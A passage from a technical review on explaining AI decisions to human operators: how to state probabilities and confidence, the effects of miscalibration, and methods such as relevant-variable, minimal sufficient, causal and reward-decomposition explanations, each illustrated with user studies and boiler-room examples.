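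In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed data from the scouting game and from a later study in which the robot drew its explanations from decision trees. A script fixed the sensor readings, so different outcomes came from the players' own choices. Even so, in the scouting data, players who made 20 percentage points more correct decisions rated the robot's benevolence about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for the type of robot and message. Correct decisions were not reliably linked to ratings of the robot's ability, but far fewer people had given complete answers for those ratings. A good rating after a successful mission is therefore weak evidence that the player understood the robot's explanations.

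An operator who must decide now and report faults later needs information for both tasks. One line could provide it, such as "30% chance of danger; camera and microphone disagree." The probability helps the operator decide, and the disagreement helps them report a possible sensor fault. The scouting experiments never tested a combined message like this.

### Words, percentages and frequencies

The scouting robot expressed its confidence as a percentage, though many people would have preferred to write a word such as "likely". Research on how people read probabilities mostly concerns patients and the public rather than operators, but it consistently finds that words are a poor choice when a decision depends on the number.

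Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that paid 200 pence if they won. One group saw the chance of winning as a number, and the other saw a phrase used in the UN climate panel's reports. "Likely" stood for 75%, but people interpreted it as anything from 25% to 100%. Even those who read it as 75% to 80% priced their tickets about 23 pence lower than people who saw "75%". The gap was smaller at 50%, and there was no reliable gap at 1%, 25% or 99%. Printing a key beside the word may therefore not be enough, though the study tested possible gains, and operators mostly have to weigh losses.

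People overestimate small risks when they are described in words, and small risks matter more in a boiler room. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, they estimated the chance of a "rare" side effect at 18.0%, compared with 2.1% when they saw the numerical equivalent. A boiler operator who made the same mistake would see "rare" as a clear reason to close the valve when the true risk called for waiting.

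Professional experience doesn't give a word a fixed meaning either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) reports what people in Scotland thought "likely" meant in avalanche warnings. When asked for a frequency, 54% of users and 53% of professional forecasters put it at 50% or less. When users were asked for a percentage, only 18% did. People's interpretation depends partly on how they are asked for it, and a designer can't rely on a dictionary definition.

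The broadest evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a review project that collected 1,119 findings from 316 papers on communicating health probabilities. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports strong evidence against using words or the "1 in X" format to convey probabilities, and concludes that no single format suits every task. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), also from the project, reports that "1 in 10" feels like a bigger chance than "10%" or "10 in 100", which feel about the same as each other. It remains unclear whether putting a word beside the number helps.

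Researchers disagree about whether percentages or frequencies are easier to understand. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, states that people consistently find "X out of 100" easier. Among the studies covered in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), some favoured rates, some favoured percentages and some found no difference. One large study found that each extra decimal place made a percentage harder to remember, which is a good reason to write 78% rather than 78.3%.

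The disagreement is partly about terms. Some writers call any "X out of 100" a natural frequency, while Ancker and colleagues use the term only for a set of counts from one group of cases, which a reader can use to work out what new evidence means. The microphone example gives such a set. Of 100 buildings, 30 have gunmen, and the microphone picks up talk in 24 of those 30 and in 7 of the other 70, so 24 of the 31 alarms are real. If the same facts were given as percentages (30%, 80% and 10%), most people would have to look up a formula.

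A randomized trial, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), supports natural frequencies for interpreting a single medical test. For several tests in a row, giving the odds before testing and a multiplier for each result worked better. In the microphone example, the odds of danger are 30 to 70, and suspicious talk is eight times as common where there are gunmen, so the odds become 240 to 70, which is again 77%. A second sensor would need only one more multiplication, if its errors were independent of the microphone's.

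The POMDP has already done this calculation, so a plain percentage is enough for most operators. Frequencies or odds become useful when the operator has evidence the robot lacks, for example if they saw someone run into the building.

The wording also has to make clear which event the percentage refers to. In the scouting game, "78% confident" meant a 78% chance of danger after "dangerous" but a 22% chance of danger after "safe", and 22% is almost exactly the threshold in the later version. According to Ancker and colleagues, people tend to see a bad event as more probable when the text gives the chance that it will happen than when it gives the chance that it won't. Always stating the chance of danger would save the player from subtracting and keep the figures comparable across buildings.

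The choice of words matters more now that designers can have a language model write the explanation instead of using a template. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models' readings of probability words with those of people in 20 earlier studies. The models ranked the words in much the same order as people did but generally assigned them higher probabilities. If a model chooses words by its own scale, readers will therefore tend to underestimate the risk. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) also found that models differ from people in how they express uncertainty. People differ from one another too. In one of the studies behind that paper's human benchmark, the middle half of readings of "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. Giving operators the original number avoids both the mismatch between models and people and the variation among people.

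### When the stated confidence is wrong

A confidence figure is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct. Wang and colleagues used the probability in the robot's model as its confidence, but they note that the two are not generally the same. An error in the model can make them differ.

Suppose the robot's model assumes that the camera misses 30% of gunmen, but the camera has broken and misses all of them. As before, 30 buildings in 100 have gunmen. The model predicts that the camera will show no gunmen in 9 of those 30 buildings and in all of the other 70, so when it shows none, the robot computes the chance of danger as 9 in 79, or 11%. Without another sensor to contradict the camera, the robot's message would give 89% confidence that the building is safe. The real chance of danger is 30%.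 With a threshold of 22%, the message leads the player to leave the gear off when it should be on, even though it faithfully reports what the robot computed.

People rarely notice such errors. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

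| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over people's first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in the system's confidence score, in either direction, removed around 40% of the benefit. People accepted more wrong advice when the score was too high and rejected more correct advice when it was too low. Only 26% of those with the overconfident system and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognized the problem.

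A confidence figure can be right on average and still not help an operator decide which verdicts to doubt. A robot that is right about five buildings in six could attach "83%" to every verdict and be perfectly calibrated. The scouting robot's figure helped because it was lower for the wrong verdicts than for the right ones. A designer has to check for both properties, and the second can disappear if a fault affects all the sensors at once.

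In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues tested whether it helps to warn people that the score is unreliable. They told participants whether the system was overconfident or underconfident and showed them during practice how often it was right. About three-quarters now recognized the miscalibration, and people with the overconfident system accepted less wrong advice. But those people also trusted the system's suggestions less and rejected more good ones, and their final results did not significantly improve. They had learned that "80%" was too high but still had to guess the right figure for each photograph. Engineers with a log of past verdicts and outcomes are much better placed to correct the score, and they can do so before operators see it.

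## Reducing a justification to the factors that decide it

Wang and colleagues decided by hand which parts of the robot's model to show, and their first choice of sensor readings failed. A program could select the parts itself, given a rule for which ones matter to a recommendation. Researchers proposed two such rules in 2008 and 2009. One identifies the fact about the current situation that most affects the expected reward, and the other finds the fewest future rewards needed to prove that the recommended action is best. Both work on a factored MDP, which describes each state with a set of variables, such as water level and steam pressure.

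### A training assistant for power plants

Emergencies in power plants are rare, so new operators get little practice with them and experienced ones forget what to do. In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues describe an assistant that lets operators practise on a simulator. The simulated plant has a drum (a tank of water) whose level can become unstable, and the trainee must use control valves to return it to a safe state. Four variables describe the state: drum pressure, main steam flow, feed-water flow and the power the plant is generating. An MDP supplies the best action. If the trainee takes a different action, or the right one at the wrong time, the assistant gives the correct action and a reason. The session ends if the trainee makes a critical error.

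At first, an expert wrote the reasons. Each explanation contained the recommended action, a few sentences of justification and a diagram of the plant with one variable highlighted. In one example, the recommended action was to close the feed-water valve, and the diagram highlighted power generation because the plant was producing none.

Ten people with varying experience of running power plants tested these explanations. They all practised with the assistant, which pointed out their errors and suggested actions, but only one of the two groups also saw explanations. Both groups then dealt with similar emergencies without the assistant. The group that had seen explanations did significantly better, needing fewer attempts to reach the goal without errors. The sample was very small, but the trial measured what people could do without help, which is what a trainee needs. It did not test automatically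 generated explanations, because the expert had written all the text.

Writing explanations took the expert a lot of time. The researchers noticed that every one of them was built around a single variable, so they designed a program to find it:

1. Take the current state and change one variable, leaving all the others as they are.
2. Look up the value function for each new state and note how far the value moves.
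3. Do the same for every variable, and pick the one that moves the value most.
4. If variables tie, count how many changes to each one would also change the best action, and pick the variable with the higher count.

In the boiler example, suppose the water level can be low, normal or high, and there is a risk of shutdown only when it is high. The price of lost output can be standard or triple. Currently, the level is high and the price is standard.

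| Change to the current state | Close the valve | Wait | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | −10 | Close | −5 |
| Level becomes normal | −5 | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Level becomes low | −5 | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Price triples | −15 | −10 | Wait | −10 |

Level and price each change the value by 5 units, so they tie. The program picks the level because two possible changes to it would change the best action, compared with only one for the price.

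The tie-break depends on how finely the designer divides each variable. If the model split "triple" into five price bands, and waiting was the better choice in all of them, price would win five to two, even though nothing about the boiler had changed.

A more serious weakness is that the program ranks factors by their effect on the value and considers the decision only to break ties. Suppose fuel could become more expensive, costing the plant another 20 units whether the operator closes the valve or waits. The value would fall from −5 to −25, a much larger change than level or price can cause. The program would highlight the fuel price and never reach the tie-break, even though the fuel price doesn't affect whether to close the valve. Counting changes in the best action first would avoid this mistake.

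Anyone rebuilding the program also has to correct a printed definition. The paper's prose describes changing the variable being scored, but the definition beside the formula keeps that variable fixed and changes a different one. In a model with two variables, following the definition would give each variable the other's score. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) supports the version in the prose, in which only the variable of interest changes and all the others stay fixed.

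A smaller discrepancy is that the formula in the paper subtracts the lowest value from the highest, while the 2008 presentation takes the largest change from the current value. If the current value is −10 and changes in pressure could make it −20 or 0, pressure scores 20 by the formula and 10 by the presentation. A second variable that could only raise the value from −10 to 5 would score 15 either way, so pressure would be selected under the formula and the second variable under the presentation.

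The program chose the same variable as the expert in all ten cases that Elizalde and colleagues compared, although it needed the tie-break for some of them. They also tested the two criteria separately on a sample of 30 states and found strong general agreement with the expert. They preferred the value-based criterion because it gave more specific answers, so the problem with the fuel price may seldom arise in their plant. However, the program had only four variables to choose from, and the researchers had modelled the method on expert explanations.

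To turn the chosen variable into text, the program looks up the variable, the action and the related component in a knowledge base about the plant, then adjusts the detail to the trainee's level. An explanation about the feed-water valve includes some information about control valves for intermediate trainees, and novices also get more general information about valves. In a later evaluation, the group found the complete automatic explanations similar to an expert's. That is encouraging, but the ten-person trial measured the improvement in training only for the expert's own text, so the automatic explanations may not produce the same improvement.

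### Minimal sufficient explanations

The relevant variable tells a trainee what to look at, but not what the action should achieve. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain an action by its expected results instead. Their method relies on occupancy frequency, the number of times the system can expect to visit a state if it starts from the present one and follows its policy, with later visits discounted:

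$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda(s)$$

Here s₀ is the present state and π(s) is the action the policy assigns to state s. The term δ is 1 for the present state, because the system is already there, and 0 for every other state. The sum adds the visits from later transitions, multiplied by the discount factor γ. For example, if γ is 0.95 and the system never leaves its present state, the occupancy frequency of that state is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on, which adds up to 20.

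A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of each state's occupancy frequency multiplied by its reward. A large model would have millions of these terms, so Khan and colleagues group the states that earn the same amount of the same kind of reward. Each group then has one term, which is how often the system expects to earn that reward multiplied by how much the reward is worth.

A minimal sufficient explanation is the fewest reward terms that prove the recommended action better than every alternative in the model. To find it, the program calculates a cautious value V_E for a set of terms E:

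$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_{\min}$$

The terms in the explanation count in full. Every term outside it counts as if it earned the lowest possible reward, r_min. The explanation is sufficient if

$$V^*(s_0) \ge V_E > Q(s_0, a) \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

If the chosen terms beat every rival even with the worst assumption about the rest, nothing in the omitted terms can overturn the recommendation.

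The program finds the smallest such set as follows:

1. Calculate the occupancy frequency of each reward under the recommended action.
2. Calculate each term's gain, λ(r − r_min), which is how much V_E rises when the term joins the explanation.
3. Sort the terms from the largest gain to the smallest.
4. Add terms in that order until V_E is higher than the value of the best rival.
5. Write a sentence for each term.

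Adding the terms with the largest gains first always gives the shortest explanation, because how much a term raises V_E doesn't depend on which terms are already included.

For example, suppose a recommended action has three terms and the lowest possible reward is zero:

| Term | Contribution | V_E with this term and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 × 100 | 86 | 86 |
| 0.9 × 20 | 18 | 104 |
| 0.6 × 10 | 6 | 110 |

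If the best rival is worth 80, the first term is enough, since 86 is more than 80 even if the other two terms contribute nothing. A rival worth 95 requires two terms, and one worth 105 requires all three. Close decisions therefore tend to need longer explanations, although an operator is most likely to want a quick answer when two options look alike.

The minimum reward matters too. If it were −10, the two omitted terms alone would subtract 15 from the 86, leaving 71, and the first term would no longer be enough to beat a rival worth 80. An explanation therefore gets longer when the outcomes it would otherwise omit could be very bad.

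Khan and colleagues show that the method picks the same terms if a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number or adds a constant to all of them. This makes the method useful for finding faults, because a changed explanation means the model has changed in some way other than the scale or offset of its rewards.

### How short the proofs are

Khan and colleagues tried the method on two problems. The first was advising computer science students on which two electives to take each term, with 21 possible pairs. The students had to pass six electives in three terms and cover three subject areas. The MDP's transition probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The second problem came from a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands. The explanations were for a nurse or carer checking whether the prompts made sense.

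The researchers generated explanations for many starting situations in each problem. They also compared the value of the second-best action with that of the best:

| Terms needed | Course advice: situations | Second-best value as a share of the best | Handwashing: situations | Second-best value as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 46% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 81% | 142 | 51% |
| 3 | 0 | – | 94 | 62% |
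| 4 | 0 | – | 119 | 68% |
| 5 | – | – | 2 | 61% |
| 6 | – | – | 25 | 69% |

Explaining a course recommendation took at most two of the four possible terms, and explaining a handwashing prompt took at most six of 19. Explanations were generally longer when the competing action was closer in value to the recommended one, as expected from the arithmetic. Five-term explanations were an exception, but they covered only two situations.

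The length of these explanations depends on how many different rewards the designer has defined rather than on the number of states in the model. The explanations for handwashing were longer than those for course recommendations, although the handwashing model has only 207,360 states and the course model has 117.4 million. Once the researchers had computed the policy and the second-best action, an ordinary laptop of the time took about one second to explain a course recommendation and four seconds to explain a handwashing prompt. A system with a simple reward function can therefore have short, faithful explanations even if its model is large.

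### Proof is not comprehension

The program fills in one of three sentence templates, all of which give the action, the result and its occupancy frequency. If the frequency is at least twice as high as for any other action, the program adds that it is higher than for the others. If it is the highest by a smaller margin, the program describes it as "as high as any other action". Otherwise it makes no comparison. For example, a student might read that taking CS343 and CS448 is likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which is as high as any other action.

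A student can't check the proof from this sentence because it gives neither the size of the reward nor the value of the rival action. The phrase "as high as any other action" may also hide a real advantage, since the student would see the same words whether the next-best pair of courses had a frequency of 0.85 or 0.5.

The boiler example shows how much a valid proof can leave out. Its rewards cover shutdowns (0 or −100) and lost output (0 or −5). The program first assumes the worst for both, so closing the valve is worth −105. Adding the term "no shutdown" raises this to −5, which is better than the −10 for waiting, so the proof is complete. The lost output never appears because the program has already assumed that the full 5 units are lost. The operator would read that closing the valve is likely to lead to "no shutdown" about 1 time, which is as high as any other action. The program uses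 this wording because 1 is less than twice the 0.9 for waiting, but an operator could easily take it to mean that waiting is just as safe.

The sentence also omits the two figures behind the 5% threshold, the chance of a shutdown and the penalty for closing the valve. A short explanation is not a reliable sign of a clear-cut decision. If the chance of a shutdown were 6%, waiting would be worth −6 and a single term would still be enough, even though a small correction from the operator could reverse the advice.

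Occupancy frequencies are also hard to read because they are discounted. One handwashing explanation justifies doing nothing partly because this leads to no prompt "about 12.71 times". With a discount factor of 0.95, the frequencies for all 100 planning steps add up to only about 20, so 12.71 means that no prompt is necessary about 64% of the time, with early steps counting more than later ones. A carer who knows only that the system plans over 100 steps might think that it expects to prompt at most of them.

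Khan and colleagues interpret the discount factor of 0.95 as a 5% chance that the whole process ends after each step, which is mathematically equivalent. On this reading, 12.71 is the expected number of steps without a prompt before the process ends, but real handwashing doesn't work this way. The researchers accept that the numbers may seem odd if a designer has added a discount factor only to make the computation easier, and suggest that someone may have to explain discounting to the user. Converting the figure before showing it would be simpler.

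### What students thought

To see how people received the explanations, Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five recommendations each. The program had explained three of them and human advisers had explained two. This gave 111 responses to the program's explanations:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Understood the explanation without other information | 59% |
| Believed it was accurate | 76% |
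| Found that it added information that helped them decide | 71% |
| Wanted more information than it gave | 69% |

At least 28% of responses must have come from students who understood the explanation and still wanted more. Some wanted to see the frequencies for other actions, which the program had already calculated, or to know where the probabilities came from. But the main complaint was that the model did not consider students' interests, their career plans or the difficulty of the courses.

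The advisers made the same objection. They thought the explanations would help struggling students focus on requirements they might miss, and they found the transition probabilities useful for checking their own ideas about which courses were hard. But they doubted that an online system could replace them, because they also consider a student's interests and career plans. Khan and colleagues replied that a designer could add preferences to the model. That is true, but the explanations cannot mention preferences until someone adds them. In a later paper, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge that their method cannot justify the transition probabilities or rewards, and can only justify an action as best on the assumption that those are right.

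Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign of the explanation's influence, but it may not have led to better decisions. A student who disliked a course for a good reason that the model left out could have been right the first time. In most of the other 17 cases, students kept their view because of a factor missing from the model. The most useful effect of such an explanation for an operator may be that it shows which aims the recommendation was based on, so the operator can notice what is missing.

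Asked which explanations were easier to understand, 65% of students chose the advisers' and 32% chose having both, so at most one student preferred the program's alone. Having both was the most common choice for most convincing (57%) and most trustworthy (46%). The advisers could talk about particular courses in ordinary terms, while the program had only variable names and frequencies. These results are all students' opinions, and the study did not test whether students could predict the next recommendation or spot a bad one.

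Many students also asked why the program had preferred its choice to theirs. Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same terms for the student's preferred action, which was a first step towards answering questions about rejected actions. They left two harder problems open. The first is how to explain an action in a POMDP by visits to states that nobody can observe. For the boiler with the doubtful gauge, the explanation would have to cover both possible water levels. The second is reinforcement learning with an unknown or partly known model. The designers of a model-free system would have to estimate occupancy frequencies by running the policy many times, probably in a simulator.

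### Looking for causes

The relevant-variable rule can miss variables that decide the action, because it changes only one variable at a time. Suppose the boiler's steam pressure and water level are both high, and either one alone would make closing the valve the best action. Lowering just one leaves the other dangerously high, so the value stays at −5. The program would therefore give both variables a score of zero, although they are the only reasons to close the valve.

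*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a formal definition of cause. In simplified form, a variable causes a decision if changing it would change the decision, possibly after changing some other variables that would have made no difference by themselves. If the pressure were normal, the system would still recommend closing the valve. If the level were then normal too, it would recommend waiting. The level is therefore a cause, and so is the pressure by the same reasoning.

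A cause gets a score for responsibility, which falls as the number of other variables that have to change rises:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

W is the set of other variables that must change first. In the example, W contains one variable, so the level and the pressure each have a responsibility of ½. A variable that could by itself change the decision would have a responsibility of 1. The researchers' algorithm, MeanRESP, averages over many possible changes, so a variable scores higher if more of its alternative values would change the decision. It can also score sets of variables that matter only together.

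Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows, so Nashed and colleagues also provide a version that checks a random sample. This version can miss a cause, but it never reports a variable that fails the definition. It is least likely to miss causes with high responsibility, which an operator most needs to see.

The same search works on other parts of an MDP. The program can try a different reward or transition probability instead of a different water level, recompute the policy and check whether the action changes. The relevant-variable rule covers only the variables of the current state, and minimal sufficient explanations cover only rewards.

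Nashed and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a simulated robot that can travel to several goals and stop for repairs. When the robot lost a point for each repair, the rewards at two of the goals were causes of its decision to turn left. When it gained two points instead, only one of those rewards was still a cause, because the robot now planned to collect repair points repeatedly and would never reach the other goal. A designer who saw that the other goal's reward no longer affected the decision would have good reason to look for a mistake in the reward function.

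A list of causes comes closer than a minimal proof to showing an operator what would change the advice. For the original boiler, the causes would include the chance of a shutdown, the cost of a shutdown and the cost of closing the valve. These are the three figures with thresholds, but the responsibility score does not give the thresholds.

*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes a related approach for settings with several agents. Its system samples alternative versions of events from any model that can predict future states, and ranks the causes it finds.

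### Which factors people prefer

Nashed and colleagues compared their explanations with the older methods by asking 189 people to watch three short clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from the causal method, one each for variables of the current state, future states, rewards and transition probabilities. The others came from adapted versions of the methods by Elizalde and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. The order, from most to least preferred, was:

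1. causal explanations from the current state or from future states (no reliable difference between them)
2. Elizalde and colleagues' relevant variable
3. causal explanations from rewards or transition probabilities (again no reliable difference)
4. Khan and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanation
5. Wang and colleagues' probabilities

For each kind of information, people preferred the causal explanation to the older one. But they also preferred the relevant-variable explanation, which came from a rule published more than 15 years earlier, to two of the four causal explanations. The kind of information seems to have mattered at least as much as how it was selected, and people liked hearing about the traffic more than about rewards or probabilities.

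The causal explanations may also have done better partly because they were more complete. In one example, the older method's explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car would have hit something in the left lane within two seconds, and that the right lane was empty. Most people would prefer the second version regardless of how a program produced it. Khan and colleagues' method was probably also at a disadvantage because every explanation took the form "The car did this because…" instead of using their own templates, which compare the action with others.

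These rankings don't show which explanation helps a person to act. A second study, with 199 people, partly addressed this question. The researchers told some participants that they were passengers and others that they could take over the driving. After each explanation, they asked the potential drivers whether they would take control. All the explanations came from the causal method. Those based on the current traffic led to the fewest requests for control in every scenario, while those based on rewards seemed to lead to the most. The choice of factors may therefore affect whether an operator intervenes, even when every explanation is faithful to the same policy. But the researchers did not measure whether taking over would have been the right decision, so few requests could mean either well-founded confidence or overreliance.

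## Dividing a predicted value into kinds of reward

Minimal sufficient explanations and causal searches both need a model that predicts what each action will lead to. A model-free system has only its action values, and nobody can work backwards from −10 to the losses that produced it. Reward decomposition avoids the problem by having the system learn the parts of each action value separately. The designer sorts the rewards into kinds, such as shutdowns and lost output, and the system learns an action value for each kind. It still chooses by the total:

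$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here c is a kind of reward, and Q_c(s,a) is the expected future reward of that kind from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

### Learning the parts

After each action, the system updates every part by the same rule:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R_c(s,a) + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

R_c(s,a) is the reward of kind c just received for action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, a′ is the action the system takes there, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience changes the estimate. In the boiler example, with α at 0.1, a shutdown would change the shutdown part of the value of waiting from −10 to −19 and leave the lost-output part at 0.

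All the parts of a predicted value have to be based on the same next action. Russell and Zimdars showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) that learning the parts with Sarsa, which uses the next action the system actually takes, produces the best overall policy. If each part is learned separately with Q-learning, it is based on the next action that is best for that part alone, and the overall policy is worse.

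For example, suppose that closing the valve loses 12 units, and that an operator who waits without incident faces the same choice once more. Waiting is then worth −19, because the operator's best second choice is to wait again, which means running the 10% risk twice. Closing the valve now is better, at −12. But a separate shutdown part would be calculated as if the operator closes the valve next time, and a separate output part as if the operator waits. The two parts would add up to −10, which would make waiting look better than closing the valve.

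Early work split rewards to help systems learn, because each part may depend on only a few features of the state. Splitting the reward need not make a system perform worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines split values with summaries of behaviour, and reports that systems learned comparably well with and without the split in a simulated motorway.

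### Reading the split

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), used the parts to explain why a system prefers one action to another. For the original boiler, the parts are:

| | Lost output | Shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Wait | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Advantage of closing | −5 | +10 | +5 |

The last row shows the value of closing minus the value of waiting for each kind of reward. From it, an operator can see what the recommended action would gain and lose, and how much either figure would have to change to reverse the recommendation.

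The table still doesn't show the risk itself, but if every shutdown carries a penalty of 100 units and at most one can happen, dividing 10 by 100 gives the 10% risk. A designer could do that division before displaying the result.

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) points out that the last row gets longer with more kinds of reward. To shorten it, Juozapaitis and colleagues list only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If closing the valve scores +10 on shutdowns, +2 on pipe stress, −5 on lost output and −1 on valve wear, the disadvantages add up to 6, so the +10 is enough by itself. A second list gives the fewest disadvantages needed to show that each of those advantages matters, which here is the −5 for lost output.

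Khan and colleagues' version of a minimal sufficient explanation must instead show that the chosen action beats every alternative, even assuming the worst about anything the explanation omits. The newer version compares only two actions, but it needs no transition probabilities, and the companion list shows the lost output.

### The tank game

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of an experiment first published in 2019 as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The researchers built a simple war game in which a reinforcement-learning system controls a tank. At each turn the tank must attack one of up to four objects. The system gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to its own side. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with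 its remaining health.

The researchers defined six kinds of reward, with separate ones for the damage and the destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. They trained a small neural network for each kind over 30,000 games. The display drew each part of an action value as a bar, so four possible attacks produced 24 bars.

They also produced saliency maps, pictures of which parts of the input most affect the system's output. A common way to make one is to alter the input and see what happens:

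1. Change one property of one object on the map. For example, turn a large fort into a small one, turn a friend into an enemy, or remove a tank.
2. Give the altered map to the network and read the new value for one kind of reward.
3. Record how far the value moved, ignoring whether it went up or down.
4. Colour the object's position, from black for no effect to white for the largest effect found across 16,855 games.

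Health is a quantity, so the program raised and lowered it by 30% and kept the larger effect. Each bar had five maps, one each for health, size, tank, friend or enemy, and city or fort, so the 24 bars had 120 maps.

A white fort on such a map strongly affects the predicted value, but the map doesn't show whether the fort makes an attack more or less attractive. The method also alters only one thing at a time, as Elizalde and colleagues do to find their relevant variable, so two dangers that are each enough on their own to justify the same action would both appear black.

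### What 124 people learned

Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer-science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half were studying engineering, and 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned each session of one to six people to one of four treatments: no explanation, saliency maps, reward bars, or both. Participants in all four treatments saw the game and the score.

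After a 20-minute tutorial, participants worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one they predicted which object the system would attack, and only then saw the attack and any explanation. The predictions therefore tested what people had learned from earlier explanations, not how well they could judge a recommendation with its explanation on the screen, which operators more often have to do.

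At the end, participants described how the system worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas, each worth a quarter of the marks: the system behaves consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

Only people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, those with reward bars scored significantly higher than those without them (p = 0.012), while the advantage for saliency maps was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086). Both pooled comparisons include the group that saw both explanations, so they don't show that either bars or maps work alone.

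The scoring may also have favoured the bars. The tutorial introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, and "maximizes its score" was worth a quarter of the marks. Of the 46 people who mentioned that idea, 36 had seen bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the system behaved differently when its tank was close to destruction. Ten of the 15 people who noticed this had seen maps.

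Better descriptions did not translate into consistently better predictions:

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people with no explanation were right |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with no explanation did best, and people with both did worst |
| 4 and 7 | Both groups with reward bars did best, though most people were wrong |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than 25% |

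At decisions 4 and 7, the system left alone an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly object and attacked something else. None of the six kinds of reward was for hitting enemy tanks, and people who saw the reward bars could discover this. Without the bars, many people assumed that the system would protect friendly objects, as they would have done. Reward bars are useful here because they show how the system's rewards differ from the operator's values.

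Anderson and colleagues think that people given both explanations had too much to consider at decisions 6, 9 and 11. At decision 6, one such participant tried to combine the tank's health, friend or enemy status and the target's health, and got the answer wrong. A participant given no explanation correctly picked the enemy with the lowest health. This interpretation is plausible, but three decisions are weak evidence for it. If all four groups had been equally good, the same groups would come best and worst at three or more of the 14 decisions about one time in ten, assuming the decisions are independent.

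The evidence of extra effort is stronger. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people who saw reward bars reported higher mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a gap of about half a standard deviation (effect size 0.54). People with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. They could also open four rows of saliency maps, while the maps-only group had one, so some of the burden came from the larger set of maps rather than from combining the two explanations.

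Reward bars also changed what people based their guesses on. In an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, people with bars alone guessed the next attack by imagining which bars it would produce, compared with 1.0 among people with maps alone. They cited the current state of the game for 9.1 decisions, compared with 11.6 among people with no explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest that looking at the bars left people less time for the game map. For a boiler operator, the equivalent would be spending less time looking at the gauges.

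Overall, the results favour showing explanations on request, as the researchers recommend. At the four easy decisions, most people needed no help at all.

### Penalties for attacks that never came

The reward bars also revealed a fault in the system. It often predicted strongly negative values for damage to friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, yet once trained it never seemed to attack a friend if it had any other target. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to the training method.

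During training, the system sometimes attacked random objects to discover good moves, and some of those attacks hit friends. Sarsa learns the value of the system's actual behavior, including the random attacks. The researchers switched off the random attacks after training, but the predicted values still included the negative reward from hitting friends.

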